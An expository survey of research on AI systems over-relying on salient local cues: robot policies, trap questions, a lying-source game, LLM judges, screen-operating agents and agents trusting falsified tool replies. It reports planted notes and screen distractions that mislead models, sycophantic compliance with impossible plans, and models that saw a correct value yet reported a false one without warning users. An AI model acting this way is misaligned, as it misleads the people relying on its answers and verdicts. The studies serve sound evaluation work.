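π0.5 had not lost the ability to find things. When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, the attention from the words naming it moved to the bottle's new position. Attention is weak evidence of what drives a policy, for much the same reasons as a saliency map, so they also cut connections inside the network and watched the arm. They used a stricter count, under which the intact policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes.

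- With the image patches unable to read the instruction, it reached the object in 0 episodes.
- With the action expert unable to read the instruction directly, it reached the object in 64.

In π0.5, the instruction therefore guides the arm to the object through the image but pulls it back to the old place through the direct connection. In the original scenes, both routes led to the same spot, so π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts after the direct connection was cut. A test using only those scenes would have suggested that the connection hardly mattered. π0 never reached the moved object after either cut, so it may have had no usable link between an object's name and its position.

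Guidance that exaggerates the whole instruction strengthens both effects, which may explain some of its mixed results. After the swap, it cut π0.5's reaches for a can of alphabet soup from 21 to 5 in 50 episodes, and the arm mostly went to the butter that now stood in the soup's old place. Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the effects separately, in an approach they call pathway-separated guidance. They compute

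v′ = v + 5g − d,

where g is the change in v due to image patches reading the object names and d is the change due to the action expert reading the instruction directly. On the LIBERO-Object tasks with swapped objects, reaches rose from 22.0% to 52.6% and success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on ordinary tasks slipped only from 96.7% to 95.2%.

These figures may be slightly too high, because the team chose the value of 5 using a few tasks and starting positions that were also part of the evaluation. The method did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name barely drew attention to the right object. It also worked less well when the target was farther from its old place. Beyond 30 cm, reaches rose from 24% to 50%, but success rose only from 6% to 13%.

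### Body position against the scene

If a cup slips from a robot's gripper on the way to a box, the arm's positions are still those of a successful delivery, but the camera shows the cup on the table. In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term false completion for cases where the policy has declared the task finished (d = 1) but the images do not show the goal met (G = 0). A VLA usually has no way to announce that it is done, so the researchers infer d from its behaviour, setting it to 1 once the movements stop changing much.

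To create the conflict on a real arm, they made the gripper close too early, near a cup but not around it. The body readings matched those of a grasp, but the cameras showed an empty gripper. They ran 50 trials of π0 as usual and 50 with the body readings set to zero.

| Body readings | Carried on to the goal | Went back for the cup | Success in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 70% |
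| Set to zero | 17 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 40% |

The body readings are the local cue, and the cup's position, which the policy could see throughout, is the global state. The two sets of trials differed only in these readings, which is strong evidence that they caused most of the failures. The readings didn't cause every failure, since the arm carried on without them in about a third of the trials, perhaps because pictures of a closed gripper near a cup resemble a successful grasp.

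Li and colleagues conclude from the last column that body readings carry information that vision can't replace. That seems too strong. The policy was trained with those readings and had probably never received a row of zeros in their place, so some of the 30-point drop may come from the unfamiliar input. A fairer comparison would use a policy trained without the readings from the start.

Zhao and colleagues compared π0.5 policies trained with and without body readings in simulated kitchens. Without the readings, policies succeeded on 54.6% of attempts at 45 short tasks. With the readings added in one of five ways, they succeeded on 55.7% to 57.7%, and only the best result was clearly above the baseline. The robots, policies and tasks differ from Li and colleagues', but a gain of one to three points suggests that a policy can often manage without body readings if it never learns to depend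 on them.

The readings help with different tasks depending on how they enter the network. Writing them into the text prompt raised performance on picking and placing by 7.0 points. Adding them as tokens beside the image and the instruction raised performance on doors and drawers by 6.1 points but lowered it on knobs and switches by 1.2 points.

A short history of body-position readings can help a robot policy much more than a single reading. On 20 longer tasks, Zhao and colleagues fed readings directly to the part of the network that generates movements. The policy succeeded 28.2% of the time with the current reading and 39.0% with the last eight. Repeating the current reading eight times gave 30.8%, so the gain came from information about how the arm had been moving. Supplying the same eight readings alongside the image and instruction did not improve success, and lengthening the history,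 up to 96 readings, eventually made control worse.

A history of movement also lets a policy copy its own last action, which is a standard form of causal confusion. Zhao and colleagues didn't drop any objects or create other conflicts with vision, and most of their comparisons are based on one training run. An obvious next step is to test whether the eight-reading policy is more or less prone to false completion.

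### Rebalancing vision and proprioception

Li and colleagues' own remedy, ReViP, keeps the body readings and strengthens the visual side. A separate vision-language model looks at the current images and the instruction and works out how far the task has got, for instance that the robot isn't holding the cream cheese. ReViP condenses that assessment into a vector, from which a small network computes two adjustments, γ and β, for every feature P of the image and instruction tokens:

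P′ = P + α(γP + β).

A feature with the value 2, a γ of 0.5 and a β of 0 becomes 3 when α is 1. This scaling can strengthen features relevant to the missed grasp before the policy combines them with the body readings. The observer uses the same cameras as the policy, so it can share their blind spots. But it doesn't use the joint sensors, so it gives the policy a check that is independent of the local cue.

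The team tested ReViP on eight simulated tasks. The object drops during five of them, the target swaps places with a distractor in two, and both the target and the goal move in one. π0 succeeded in 36% of episodes and ReViP in 59%. ReViP's success rate rose to 62% with an observer of 72 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, and the paper's headline gain of 26 points compares this larger version with π0.

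On the drop tasks, π0 scored 37.6% and ReViP with the large observer scored 65.2%. Setting α to zero, which switches off the adjustment, gave 38.6%. This suggests that the observer's information produced the gain, not some other difference in training. On a real arm, with objects dropped on purpose, π0 recovered in 7 of 20 trials and ReViP in 15 of 20.

The benchmark is a weak test of false completion because it reports only success, and a robot can also fail by noticing the drop and fumbling the second grasp. The results on the two tasks with swapped objects could also have another explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, π0 went to the requested object's old place after a similar swap, and a policy could do this without using its body readings. The drop tasks and the 50-trial experiment are better evidence that policies rely on joint readings more than camera images.

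### Memory and sensing in a moving robot

A wheeled robot has a similar problem with its own position. It can predict where it is from the commands it has given, or correct that prediction with its sensors. A standard method, the Kalman filter, does both:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction),

where K is the weight that the reliability formula for two cues gives the measurement.

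Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, asked whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning does something like this without being built to. The policy is not a VLA and receives its goal as coordinates instead of words. Their study includes 262 episodes with a real robot in a real building. In simulation, they altered how the robot responded to commands and, separately, corrupted its odometry, the distance estimate from its wheels. Success fell in both cases, more sharply with corrupted odometry. The policy therefore seems to use a learned model of its own motion together with its sensors, though the experiment doesn't show that it weights them as a Kalman filter would.

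Odometry is a local cue because small errors in measuring wheel movement add up over a journey. The robot also received a position estimate from a laser scanner, which doesn't accumulate error in the same way and is closer to a verified global state. An analysis of the inputs found that odometry and depth readings contributed far more to success than the laser estimate did. Yet when the team replaced the laser estimate with a less reliable one from camera images, success on the real robot fell from 100% to 42.9%. An input can therefore seem unimportant when it is correct but still greatly reduce success when it is wrong.

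The policy's memory could also mislead it. The team normally erased the memory once the robot came within 2 m of its goal, and every test run succeeded. When they left the memory intact, only 40% of runs succeeded, because the robot tended to stop too early. This resembles false completion, except that the policy was misled by an old internal estimate instead of joint readings. However, erasing the memory also meant restating the goal from the robot's current position, which may have made the last stretch easier. Memory was useful earlier in the journey. When the team also erased it every three seconds, success fell to 75%, and the robot lost track of where it had been and got stuck.

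### A visual sign against the instruction

Signs and notes differ from the other cues because someone can put them in the scene to steer the robot. *LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) added eight kinds of visual cue, including written text, arrows, hand gestures, highlights and machine-readable codes, to 40 LIBERO tasks and tested seven VLAs under different instructions.

When the instruction named one task and the sign another, no policy completed the sign's task. But the sign could still interfere with the instructed task, which the policies completed in 83.6% to 95.4% of episodes, compared with 95.8% to 98.9% without any sign. For one policy, Action-Sketcher, success was 13 percentage points lower.

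The zero is only weak reassurance because, as Qian and colleagues point out, the policies may simply be bad at following signs. When told explicitly to follow the visual cue, they completed its task in at most 61.2% of episodes, and OpenVLA-OFT never did. The instructions were probably also easy. OpenVLA-OFT completed 90.7% of them but only 0.4% of the new instructions in LIBERO-CF, which suggests that the instructions in this test named tasks it had practised in those scenes.

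With no instruction, the policies completed the sign's task in 32.2% to 60.1% of episodes, which Qian and colleagues treat as an emerging safety risk. But each sign showed a task that belonged to its scene, and Fang and colleagues' policies often did such tasks with neither a sign nor an instruction. π0.5's completion rate was 49.7% with a sign and 51.7% without one, and OpenVLA-OFT's was 59.8% with a sign and 69.1% without one. The two studies averaged over tasks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that the signs raised completion rates. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that habits tied to the scene may account for some of the behaviour.

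The signs affected the policies, though it is unclear how. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 83.1% of tasks when a highlight marked the objects and only 3.3% when geometric symbols did. The symbols may have disrupted a habit that the highlight did not. When the team replaced image overlays of text cards, signs and codes with physical versions in the scene, the completion rate without an instruction fell by 35.4 percentage points. The overlays may have been guiding the robots, or an extra object on the table may have got in the way. Showing a sign for an unusual task, with no instruction, would distinguish guidance from habit much better.

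Qian and colleagues also ran π0.5 on a real robot arm and told it to stack cups while a note reading "STOP" was in view. The robot followed the instruction. The researchers count this as correct because nobody had authorised the note. But the policy could not check who wrote it, and someone who had put the note there because a hand was in the way would consider the same behaviour wrong.

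## When does a salient detail mislead a language model that has the facts?

Someone wants to get a car washed at a car wash 50 metres from home and asks a language model whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking because the distance was short.

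The distance is the local cue, and the global state is what the task requires. The question gives the distance but doesn't mention that the car is needed, so the model has to supply that fact from general knowledge. Distance is also probably a strong cue because it decides the answer to most questions about whether to walk or drive.

A model may give the wrong answer because it lacks the deciding fact, because it has the fact but fails to retrieve it for this question, or because it retrieves the fact but gives it too little weight. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which of these happened.

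### Recognizing a trap and still falling for it

Wu and colleagues built SaliTrap, a test of 1,145 questions. Each one, unlike the car-wash question, asks for help with a plan that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, filling a battery-electric car with petrol, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Prices, distances and times surround the impossible step, with an average of six numbers per question. The right response is to point out the problem rather than carry out the plan.

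A judge model sorted the responses. The trap avoidance rate is the share of responses in which the tested model identified the problem and declined the plan. The sycophantic compliance rate is the share in which it recognized the problem early but supplied the plan anyway. In the other responses, it recognized the problem only after working through the numbers, or never raised it.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest avoidance rate of the 12 models, at 54.8%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored between 41% and 46%, and the other eight scored between 8.8% and 27.7%.

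| Model | Avoided the trap | Recognized it early but complied | Recognized it late | Never raised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 12% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 10% | 22% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 7% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 17% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.1% | 27.8% | 14% | 46% |

The last two columns are estimates from the published rates. Wu and colleagues define a "hard fail" as a response that never raises the problem, but their hard-fail rate seems to include responses that recognize the problem late. For 11 of the 12 models, the rates for hard fails, avoidance and compliance already add up to about 100%. The table separates the late cases from the hard fails.

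GLM-5.1 missed the problem about as often as Claude Opus 4.7, but its avoidance rate was half as high, mainly because it often recognized the problem and went ahead anyway. DeepSeek-R1 more often failed to raise the problem.

The paper's headline figure for this gap is too high. Its Sycophancy Index gives compliance rates after recognizing the trap of 86.2% for GLM-5.1 and 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, but it leaves out every response that recognized the trap and declined. Among responses that recognized the trap early, GLM-5.1 complied in 62% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 20%.

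To test whether the models had the relevant knowledge, the team took cases where four models had noticed the problem early but complied anyway, and asked again. When the new prompt revealed the trap, or asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding story, more than 90% of the responses became correct. This is weak evidence about whether models lack the knowledge in general, because they had already mentioned the problem in these cases. It remains unclear whether they had the knowledge when they never mentioned the problem.

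In the team's prompting experiment, a standing instruction to check first whether the task was feasible substantially raised avoidance for two models on the full set of questions. The instruction couldn't supply a missing fact about spoons or petrol, so the models must often have known the fact and failed to retrieve it. Requiring an explicit verdict on feasibility before the answer helped least, possibly because the models wrote a perfunctory verdict and then answered without using it. A model told to look for impossible plans may also reject sound ones, so such an instruction needs testing on ordinary questions too.

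Language models avoided the trap less often on questions with more numbers. Wu and colleagues model this by multiplying the odds of recognizing the trap by e^(−λ) for each number, where λ is the number's distracting effect. If λ is 0.2, six numbers multiply the odds by 0.30, which lowers a 90% chance of recognition to 73%. An irrelevant number carries no evidence, so its λ should be zero. The pattern is only a correlation, since questions with more numbers may be harder for other reasons.

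While building the question set, the team tested candidate questions on four strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They kept questions that fooled the models and rewrote others to hide the trap better, so these percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

### A lying source or a changed world

SaliTrap leaves the deciding fact out of the question, but *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) includes such a fact in the prompt as a verified record. This set-up resembles the cancelled booking example.

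The prompt describes a game with two options, M and W. In each round, one option pays 1 point and the other pays 0, and a source reports the result of the player's choice. According to the rules, the source was accurate and the payouts stayed the same through round 4. After that, the payouts may have swapped, the source may have permanently switched to reporting the opposite of every result, both may have happened, or neither.

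Suppose the reports show M paying in rounds 1 to 4 and W paying in rounds 5 and 6. Either the payouts swapped or the source started lying. Either change alone would reverse the reports in the same way, so more reports won't show which happened. If both happened, the two reversals would cancel and the reports would look normal.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had proved a general version of this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. An agent whose reward signal may be false cannot do better than guessing unless it can assume something about how the signal goes wrong. They propose giving the agent more information about the signal.

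In Nik Khah's game, the model's prompt includes a line above the log of reports that gives the actual result of round 5 or round 6 next to what the source reported for that round. The source is honest if the two match and lying if they differ. One line is enough to tell because a lying source lies every time. The source's reports are the local cue, and the hidden facts about the payouts and the source are the global state.

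The model then chooses one of two letters to indicate whether the source has been accurate, with no written reasoning. Nik Khah took the letter to which the model assigned the higher probability as its answer. Each of 64 versions of the game appeared in four styles of wording. Guessing would score 50%.

| After round 4 | Do the reports reverse? | Does the record match the report? | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
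|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | No | Yes | 84.4% | 61.7% | 74.2% |
| Payouts swapped | Yes | Yes | 75.8% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Source began lying | Yes | No | 93.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Both | No | No | 93.8% | 100% | 99.6% |

The models identified nearly every liar but often labeled an honest source a liar. When nothing had changed, Qwen 72B did so 38% of the time, even though the source's report matched the record.

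Misreading the task doesn't explain that result. Qwen 72B answered every "nothing changed" case correctly in a control whose prompt stated what had happened instead of including the record. The evidence for the swapped payouts is weaker. Nik Khah had decided in advance that a score below 90% on this control would count against a result, but the rule did not say whether to apply it to each situation separately. If it is applied separately, it counts against the swapped-payout results for Qwen 72B, which scored 88.7% on the control, and Llama, which scored 74.2%. Llama's "nothing changed" result fails another rule he set in advance. Both of Qwen 32B's results pass, and the model made false accusations in 16% and 24% of cases.

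### Why it is harder to clear an honest source

Without a record, the models relied on visible reversals in the reports. They called the source a liar in 69% to 100% of games where the reports had reversed and in 16% to 36% of games where they had not. When given a record, the models should have relied on it instead, but they did so only partly. In games with a reversal, a record that confirmed the source cut Qwen 72B's accusation rate from 100% to 58%.

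In games without a reversal, the same kind of record had the opposite effect on the two largest models, raising Qwen 72B's accusation rate from 19% to 38% and Llama's from 16% to 26%. A fixed tendency to answer "liar" can't explain the rise, because that tendency would also exist without the record. The mention of a check may itself be a cue to distrust the source, since people seldom verify a source they already trust.

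Another control gives this idea some support. When Nik Khah added a confirming record to a prompt that already stated the answer, Llama's score in the "nothing changed" cases fell from 96% to 71% and Qwen 72B's fell from 100% to 92%. Qwen 32B's score barely changed, so the effect may not be general.

Irrelevant details also affected the verdict on honest sources. The two Qwen models did 24 to 35 percentage points worse when the record covered round 6 instead of round 5. Llama did 21 to 32 points worse when the letter for "honest" came later in the alphabetical pool of answer letters. In games with a lying source, neither detail changed any model's score by more than 3.5 points. Nik Khah offers no mechanism for these effects.

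The models had the deciding fact and could use it, since they used it to catch the liars. So their failure to clear honest sources is best described as giving the record too little weight when it favours the source. Telling the models that swaps and lies were about equally common did not help, and changed scores in the swapped-payout games by between −8.6 and +2.7 points.

Models that correctly judged whether the source was lying did not always choose correctly. In a separate prompt, the models saw the same history and had to choose between two new options that only the source had reported on. If the source was lying, the option it called a loser was the winning one. In games where the Qwen models had correctly identified a liar, they chose the winning option only 12% to 20% of the time. Llama did so 37% to 44% of the time.

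Nik Khah describes this as a gap between knowing and acting. The answer format may be partly responsible. To choose correctly, a model had to work out that the source was lying and then reverse its report before giving a one-letter answer. When the prompt stated what had happened, the Qwen models chose correctly about 99% of the time, so they could do the reversal when it was the only step. Written reasoning might help them combine the two steps and also clear honest sources of suspicion.

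The study covers only two model families, both from 2024, and a single set of 64 games. Its results are good evidence that a record in the prompt doesn't guarantee a sound verdict, but they provide little evidence of how often current models would fail when allowed to reason.

### How much weight does an uncertain report get?

The record in that game is always right, but in most settings a model also has to decide how reliable a report is. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) measured that decision with two urns of coloured chips, a setup psychologists have long used to study how people update their beliefs, including their neglect of base rates.

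One urn contains a share p of red chips, where p is more than half, and the other contains the same share of blue chips. The model has to judge which urn the experimenters are using. It sees one chip from that urn, and another participant then reports the colour of a second chip. That report is true 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this and has to state its own estimate, q. In log-odds, a report of red should then shift belief towards the red urn by

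ln[((1 − p) + q(2p − 1)) / (p − q(2p − 1))].

Suppose p is 0.7. A red chip that the model sees itself adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the log odds of the red urn. A report of red with q = 0.8 adds ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, a little more than half as much. Starting from even odds, the model should be 70% sure of the red urn after seeing a red chip and 79% sure after the report as well. If q is 0.5, the report adds nothing and belief stays at 70%.

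The report is the local cue, and the urn's identity is the global state. The model cannot check the urn's identity directly, and in the first round it has no evidence about the reporter's accuracy. If the model gives the report the wrong weight, it may therefore be because it lacks a fact.

The weights varied widely across ten model configurations and 6,600 sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 set q to exactly 0.5 in 73% of sessions, which discarded the report, while Claude Opus 5 never did. GPT-5.6 Terra discarded the report in 33% to 39% of sessions and treated it as certain in 59% to 66%. After choosing q, nine of the ten configurations combined the evidence almost exactly as the formula requires, so nearly all of their error came from that choice.

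A weight of 0.5 is not obviously wrong for a stranger whose accuracy is unknown. Stronger evidence of a fault is that irrelevant descriptions changed the weight. Describing the reporter as left-handed or tall made models discard the report more often. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna discarded 46% of reports from people described as Black and 9% from people described as white, although the evidence was the same. When it used a report, it trusted people described as Black slightly more (0.85 against 0.81). Arnold and colleagues call the loss of these reports "invisibilization" and attribute it to training that teaches models not to judge people by protected traits.

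Cautionary instructions made Luna discard more reports. At low reasoning effort and without such instructions, it discarded 34% of reports from people described as Black and 13% from people described as white. After a warning that the reports were not always accurate, the rates rose to 72% and 37%. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, Luna discarded between 63% and 93% of each group's reports.

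Luna did much better when it could learn how accurate the reporter was. In a twelve-round version, the experimenters scored its estimate of the reporter's accuracy, q, and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. Its average estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76, which is close to ideal given what it had seen. By the last round it had seen the outcomes of 11 reports, about 8.8 of them true on average. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives (8.8 + 1)/(11 + 2), or 0.75. The racial gap in trust fell below 0.02 in the last rounds in four of the five configurations tested.

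Scoring without revealing the truth didn't work for Luna at low effort. It chose 0.5 in nearly every first round and kept that value for all twelve rounds. The evidence about the reporter is what corrected the weight, without any instruction about fairness.

### A judge that checks the evidence and still defers

Developers increasingly use language models to judge whether another agent has completed a task. Some of these judges have tools to query a database, inspect files or run tests before giving a verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to such tools protects a judge from a misleading note.

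The note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the agent's work and was confident that it did, or did not, meet the requirements. Brown and colleagues first ran each judge three times without the note and took the majority verdict, then ran it three times with a note that contradicted that verdict. The task's automatic checks showed which verdict was right. The note is the local cue, and the finished database or set of files, which the judge could inspect, is the global state.

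The harmful flip rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that the note turned into wrong ones, reached 40% in the worst combination of judge and task set, among four judges and five task sets. In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there whether or not it saw the note. When it saw the note, it called the database evidence strong but deferred to the expert and failed the agent.

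Deferring to an expert is sometimes reasonable. If the judge's own check is right 99% of the time and an independent expert is right 90% of the time, the log-odds rule favours the check by 11 to 1. If the check is right only 80% of the time, the rule favours the expert. A direct count of 200 rows is strong evidence, so the database verdict is hard to defend, but the same deference may be sound when the work is difficult to check.

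To find out how the verdicts changed, the team had three language models compare each judge's runs with and without the note and sort every harmful flip into one of three categories.

- In "over-trust", the judge collected much the same evidence and reached the right conclusion, then overrode it to agree with the note. It had the fact but gave it too little weight.
- In "under-investigation", the judge stopped looking too early, so it never retrieved the deciding fact. One judge saw that an agent had analysed a table of 12 employees and accepted the work. Without the note, it had checked further and found the real table of about 300,000.
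- In "hallucination", the judge invented evidence or an extra requirement to justify the new verdict.

Over-trust accounted for 67% to 75% of harmful flips by the two Claude judges. The two open-weight judges' failures were more evenly spread across the categories. One of the Claude judges, Opus 4.7, was also one of the three models that sorted the flips into categories, so the exact shares may be somewhat unreliable.

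The Claude judges were also more likely to flip on runs in which they took more steps to investigate, which counts against the idea that they flipped only because they didn't investigate. The correlation doesn't show that investigating caused the flips, because ambiguous tasks may both need more steps and leave more room for doubt.

In a related test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note that asserted a fault affected the judge's verdicts far more than one that asked the judge to check for it. Confident wording and a more credible author also increased the effect. A note that named an author but claimed nothing had about as little effect as filler text of the same length. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work flipped about one in ten correct verdicts.

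On four of the five sets of tasks, it was easier to make a judge fail good work than pass bad work, which resembles the false accusations in Nik Khah's game. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, which consists of fixing software bugs. Brown and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to make a judge fail good work there because that work passes tests.

A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful flips, in which the note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. The notes in this test always contradicted the judge. Under that condition, the instruction improves overall accuracy only if the judge is right on its own more than about 58% of the time. Most useful judges should be, though they would still miss some valid corrections. The instruction was also written with this kind of note in mind, so it may work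 less well against other misleading cues.

### Distractions on a screen

Agents that operate computers routinely receive irrelevant material in their input. An early study, *Caution for the Environment* (2024) by Xinbei Ma and colleagues, tested four types of distracting content in fixed question-and-answer cases. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that even harmless pop-ups can draw an agent away from its task. Fixed cases are easy to repeat, but they don't show whether an agent would recover a few steps later.

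MIRAGE-Bench kept the repeatable format and drew its cases from agents' real work. Zhang and colleagues froze each task just before a likely mistake and asked a model for the next action. The benchmark covers six risky situations, including pop-ups, goals that the agent can't achieve, and screens that don't change after a click.

In one case, an agent had to message two colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and Mike's chat stayed open. The agent then sent Mark's password to Mike. The local cue was its last command, to open Mark's chat, and the global state was that Mike's chat was still open. The screen showed whose chat it was, so the agent had the information it needed. We can't tell from its action alone whether it failed to read the name or read it but gave more weight to what the command should have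 done.

Zhang and colleagues report that leading models still made such errors in 2025, and that the gap between open and closed models was smaller than expected.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested seven agents in live interaction on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks. The agents worked on clean screens and on screens with one of 42 types of disturbance, such as pop-ups, delayed content, incoming calls and fake search bars. A task counted as completed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

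Every agent completed fewer tasks with the disturbances. The strongest, Self-Operating Computer, completed 85.6% of tasks without them and 71.4% with them. Two phone agents each completed 40% of the clean tasks, but with disturbances one completed 25.7% and the other 8.6%. There were 35 phone tasks, so each agent completed 14 clean tasks, and they completed 9 and 3 disturbed ones. The difference between the two agents is therefore less certain than it looks from the percentages. Claude Computer Use avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of clean runs and 78.6% of disturbed ones.

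The disturbances that changed only how a screen looked reduced task completion the least, by 16.0% relative to clean screens. Misleading or contradictory content reduced it by 26.7%, and delays and interruptions by 35.3%.

Only some of these failures involve overreliance on a local cue. A fake search bar gives the agent a false cue while the real search bar may still be in view. But when a pop-up covers a button or a page loads late, the agent may lack the information it needs when it acts. Each attempt was also limited to ten steps, so an agent that spends several of them closing pop-ups may run out before it finishes, even if nothing misled it. People completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within the same limit, so the tasks were possible. Even when an agent completed both the clean and the disturbed version of a task, it usually took very different routes.

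## Do language-model agents trust a tool's answer that they could check?

An agent calls a tool to get something it lacks, such as a recent fact or an exact calculation, so it has better reason to rely on the tool's reply than on a pop-up or a reviewer's note. But a tool can return a wrong answer in its usual format, and the agent may have enough information to detect the error. In a study of unreliable tools, Yang and colleagues asked 14 language models which animal first orbited the Earth. From memory, all 14 correctly answered Laika, a dog. When a web search returned altered results naming Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 but never orbited, several models answered Albert II.

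The search results are the local cue, and the correct answer is the global state. The agent's own memory, which was independent of the search, could reveal the correct answer. Searching again could not, because the experimenters altered every set of results.

### False replies from three tools

For web search, the team used 418 factual questions and had another language model rewrite the results to support a false answer. Some false answers were plausible, such as naming Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. Others were answers to a different question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, or were made up, such as "Teslan Fengrave".

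A sub-agent is a second language model that does part of a task and reports back. Here it summarized documents in five sentences, and the false version of a summary changed one main claim. For example, one false summary described the transformer, the network design behind most language models, as based on convolution instead of attention.

The code executor ran the agent's programs on 300 arithmetic problems. The experimenters multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half the problems they also reversed the sign.

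| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These are averages over the 14 models for plausible false answers and the smaller arithmetic errors. As before, the override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries.

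Adoption rates varied widely by model and tool. GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4% of the false calculations, while Muse Glimmer 30B adopted only 4.9%. But Muse Glimmer adopted 67.7% of the plausible false search answers, and no model resisted false replies from all three tools. Agents also adopted some less plausible errors, including 12.6% of the unrelated search answers and 24.5% of the calculations that were wrong by a factor of more than 2.

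The team repeated the search test on 90 questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the false answer 48.9% to 59.3% of the time, and their override rates were 33.3% to 40.0%. Each model answered each question once with the tool and once without, so the estimates have wide margins of error. The 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The test shows that stronger models also have the problem, but the results are too imprecise to rank them.

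False tool replies reduced accuracy more when a task needed two tools. When agents had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, accuracy fell from over 98% with correct replies to between 20% and 26% when both replies were false.

The study's highest override rate, 91.9%, is less alarming than it looks. It comes from multiple-choice questions about long documents that the agent could read only through the sub-agent's report. Without the report, the models averaged only 40.3% on these four-option questions. Random guessing gets at least two of three tries right 16% of the time, so some of the answers the models supposedly knew were probably lucky guesses.

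### The right value in the reasoning, the wrong one in the answer

Two of the Qwen models show their full reasoning. Qwen3-30B-Think reported a false calculation in 355 runs. Its reasoning contained the correct value in 259 of them (73%), but it did not warn the user in any. When the larger Qwen model reported a false calculation, its reasoning contained the correct value 64% of the time, and it warned the user 7% of the time.

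Yang and colleagues counted a value as mentioned whether or not the model endorsed it, so a mention doesn't show that the model believed the value. Still, these models often mentioned the correct value and then reported a different one. Models in the trap-question and judging experiments also noticed a problem but didn't act on it. The GPT and Gemini models show only summaries of their reasoning, so their lower rates can't be compared with those of the other models.

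Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the false answers from search and the code executor came with a warning. Muse Glimmer gave most of these warnings, since it warned the user in about half of its search cases. Without it, the rate was 1.5%.

The source of a number also mattered. Six models adopted 40.2% of false results from the code executor but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same number. This may be partly obedience, since the agents were instructed to use the executor to solve the problem. The source made little difference for search, where agents adopted 75.4% of false answers from the tool and 77.4% from the user. A model can't check a fact by working it out again, as it can with a calculation.

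Agents could have checked the executor with a single call. It multiplied every number it returned by the same factor throughout a problem, so with a factor of 1.3, a program that printed 1 would have returned 1.3. That result would have exposed the fault and shown how to undo it. Nearly every model made more calls when the outputs were false, but repeating a calculation only returned the same wrong number.

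### Is deferring to tools usually right?

Tools are built to supply what a model lacks, so an agent that trusts them will usually be right. In the study's follow-up experiments, the six models answered 94.2% of questions correctly when given correct search results, compared with about 53% from memory. Ignoring search would therefore have lost far more correct answers than it gained.

The override rate weakens this defence because it excludes questions on which the model had no better answer of its own. A sensible policy will still produce some overrides, but they are hardest to excuse when the agent had a reason to doubt the tool's answer.

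Trusting a search result makes sense for facts that change, because it may contain news that the model's training data missed, but that is no reason to change a correct answer about the first animal in orbit. Yet override rates were almost the same for facts that never change (53.9%) and facts that change fast (56.1%), so whether the agents' memory could be out of date seems to have made little difference. Agents did respond to some clues that a tool was wrong. On problems they could solve alone, they adopted 50.9% of false calculations with the correct sign and 15.5% of those with the wrong one.

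*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm of deferring to a tool by comparing agents that received tool evidence with agents that received none. All agents had the same prompt, available actions and step limit. Only the tool's output varied, providing correct evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. The misleading evidence consisted of passages about the wrong pages and continued throughout the task, so these agents could reach the right answer only by using their own knowledge.

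The comparison gives a break-even point. Let C be the agent's score with correct replies, N its score with no evidence and M its score with misleading replies. If a share f of tasks has misleading replies and the rest have correct ones, the tool is worth using when (1 − f)C + fM is greater than N. This means that f must be below

(C − N) / (C − M).

| Task and model | Correct (C) | None (N) | Misleading (M) | Break-even share |
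|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
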